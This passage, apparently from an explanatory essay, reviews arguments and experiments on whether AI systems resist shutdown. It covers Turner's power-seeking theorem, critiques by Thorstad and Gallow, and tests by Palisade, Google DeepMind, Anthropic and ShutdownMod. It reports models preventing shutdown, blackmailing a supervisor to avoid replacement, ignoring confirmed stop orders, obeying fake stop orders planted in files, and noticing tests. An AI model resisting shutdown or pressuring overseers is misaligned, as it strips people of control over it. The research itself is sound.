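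|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task, worth 10 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Nothing, because the task is done | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Running on, worth 5 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

A machine could also have a survival drive too weak to show in its behavior. Disabling the switch gains the robot 2 points during the task but only half a point afterwards. If it lost 3 points for disobeying its owner, it would leave the switch alone in every case, and an observer could not tell whether it had a survival drive. The same would be true if it valued continuing to run at only 3 points, because removing a 30% risk would then gain it less than the 1 point of effort.

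The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that Bostrom infers too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies this to off switches, using his dog as an example. The dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but when Thorstad asks, it prefers to drop them. An AI system could similarly prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop when its user asks.

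In the worked example, Thorstad's point amounts to the system giving great weight to obeying people. This is a good answer to the claim that nearly every agent will resist shutdown, but it assumes that developers can make a system give enough weight to what people ask. The instrumental argument still applies to any system that gives it too little.

### What the mathematics shows

Alexander Turner and his co-authors tried to replace the intuition with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021). They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states with actions that move an agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

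Turner and colleagues then consider which reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. They take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make avoiding shutdown the best choice. For example, suppose a robot can either shut down or settle permanently in one of three other states, and the four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so a robot that maximizes its average reward over the long run will avoid shutdown in the other 18. If the robot has more states to settle in, it will avoid shutdown in a larger share of the assignments.

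In general, for most reward functions in this sense, the best long-run policy does not end in any one particular final state. Shutdown is one such state, so most of these policies avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the rules of movement stay the same but the scoring changes, avoiding the ghosts usually remains best, because a dead player stays in a single "game over" state while a living one can reach thousands of others.

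This is a direct reply to Zador and LeCun, whom the paper cites among those who attribute fears about power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism. The proof does not involve evolution or instinct, but it does assume an agent that acts optimally and can see the whole state of a finite world. The shutdown result also requires the agent to value the distant future almost as much as the present. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks an agent cannot see the whole state. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. In the example with four states, a designer who wanted the robot to stop could assign the 4 to shutdown, though doing the equivalent in a complicated world may be hard.

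In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that randomly chosen goals favour survival as such. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and who can care about her actions themselves as well as their results. In a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. But when she has more options or a series of decisions to make, Gallow finds that she tends to leave less to chance, keep her present desires, and choose actions that allow more choices later.

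However, preferring to have later choices is not the same as preferring to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. With up to three rounds, she has four possible plans, and three of them begin with her pulling the trigger. If she picks a plan and sticks to it, she will probably start by risking her life, other things being equal.

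Gallow's example limits Turner's result but does not overturn it. Turner's theorem compares continuing with a final shutdown, which leaves no further choices. Gallow's bias towards later choices also favours continuing in that case. Their conclusions differ when the risky option offers more choices. Both also draw goals at random, which nobody building an AI system would do on purpose. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work to find out what goals future systems will have.

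### Tests of language models

Researchers now test language models for shutdown resistance, which is behaviour that prevents or delays a shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs.

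Palisade later tested 13 models. By Thorstad's account, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to comply. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over any other instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models resisted more when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's messages.

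Thorstad reads most of these results as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance, since the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came largely from one model. That reading is fair, but an operator may not know in advance how emphatic an instruction has to be to prevent resistance.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction to follow. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if Gemini went straight ahead to the shutdown. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without a warning and in 84% when the instructions told it in advance to allow a shutdown. It complied every time when the instructions also put shutdown above the mathematics and explained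 how to comply, even when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

The most informative version for the worked example gave the shutdown order only after Gemini had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. An agent that wanted only to finish the task would comply at that point, whereas one with a strong survival drive would still have a reason to resist. Google DeepMind's researchers do not rule out a mild preference for survival that an order to shut down could outweigh.

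A reader objected in the discussion below the post that ambiguity and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. On this view, the models see that shutdown would interfere with their goals but give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that a model can protect the job it is doing without a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that the instrumental argument predicts this kind of reasoning across more and more jobs. The worked example supports the reader, because a clear instruction just makes disobeying less worthwhile. Neither side needs a survival drive to explain the results.

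Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in a more dramatic set-up. In its best-known scenario, a model learns from fictional company emails that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. According to *The Law of Stop*, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the supervisor 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

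These rates do not measure how often models would do this in ordinary use, because the scenario left them few other ways to protect their goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, rates this one as weak evidence of self-preservation for that reason, and because the models sometimes cited their value to the company rather than any interest of their own. *The Law of Stop* reports a shutdown resistance rate of only about 16% in a separate benchmark with realistic, harmless scenarios.

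The newest large test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents at work. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real software developers. Seven models each received six kinds of order at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their real operator.

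Failures to stop were rare but still occurred, at overall rates of 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. In a smaller run without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%.

Some of that increase may be healthy suspicion, since a model that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage as well as easy to control. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none.

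The reasons that models gave for carrying on mostly concern the work or the order. In 38.6% of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the model questioned whether the order was genuine, and in 22% it put the task first. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3 asked to postpone one confirmed shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". This looks like the robot with 10 points at stake, although a stated reason may not be the real one, and models gave no reason in about half the failures on SWE-bench. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the models' instructions. A survival drive acquired in training might not show up in such a test.

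### Learning to fear death from books

Zador and LeCun's argument does not rule out another source of self-preservation. Language models did not evolve, but they learn by predicting text written mostly by people, who did. Human writing is full of people who dread dying and fictional machines that resist being switched off. A model given a similar scene may continue it in the same way, by trying to preserve itself.

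An experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that text can have this effect. The researchers trained some models on sample answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one, a model asked whether it is alive replies that it is not alive biologically but that its continued operation matters. The researchers trained other models on versions that left out this personal stake but still recommended keeping the system running for practical reasons.

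The researchers then tested the models in 36 new conversations, which a judge scored from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. Training on the answers with a personal stake had the strongest effect. In one conversation, which scored 8, a user of a university help desk repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending its own retention during an account migration. The training answers were written for this test, so the experiment shows that imitation can produce self-preservation, but not that imitation explains what o3 or Claude did.

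Imitation may explain better than the instrumental argument why models sometimes protect each other, because a model can usually finish its own task whether or not another one survives. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found models acting to preserve other models, and suggested that the models might be copying a human instinct to protect loved ones or even strangers. Another possibility was a general reluctance to harm other agents.

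Imitation is a claim about where a behaviour comes from, so it can overlap with the other explanations. A model might pick up a wish to live from novels and then hold it as a terminal goal. Still, the explanations lead to different predictions if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | If survival is a terminal goal | If survival only helps with a task | If the model is imitating a scene |
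|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | It still resists | It stops resisting | It depends on how familiar the scene is |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | It still resists | It stops resisting | It depends on how familiar the scene is |
| The facts are the same but the wording is dull | Little changes | Little changes | It resists less |

Google DeepMind's version with a finished task is the clearest evidence so far, and it favours the task explanation. The ShutdownMod results on timing are less clear. On SWE-bench, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models argued that they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%.

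Other experiments change too much at once to separate the explanations. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put models under threat and added a sentence stressing either the mission, the model's own value or its long-term interests. Each addition made every model tested more likely to choose a risky action. Responding to the mission fits an instrumental goal, and responding to the model's own value fits a terminal one, but a model merely following what the prompt suggested would respond to both.

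Dramatic wording causes the same difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which a chatbot was instructed to promote renewable energy at all costs. A company email then explained at length that the firm was shutting the chatbot down because the firm no longer wanted to promote renewable energy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". But when the magazine asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct, he began with an agent's ability to create subgoals, which is Omohundro's argument, not Wang's.

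Models may also realise that they are in a test. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it raised the possibility in its written reasoning that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This rose to 89% of the failures when the instructions included an advance warning. Even realistic tests have this problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each conversation was to be a test. For the recorded developer sessions, the average estimate was 43% before the order to stop and 79% after it.
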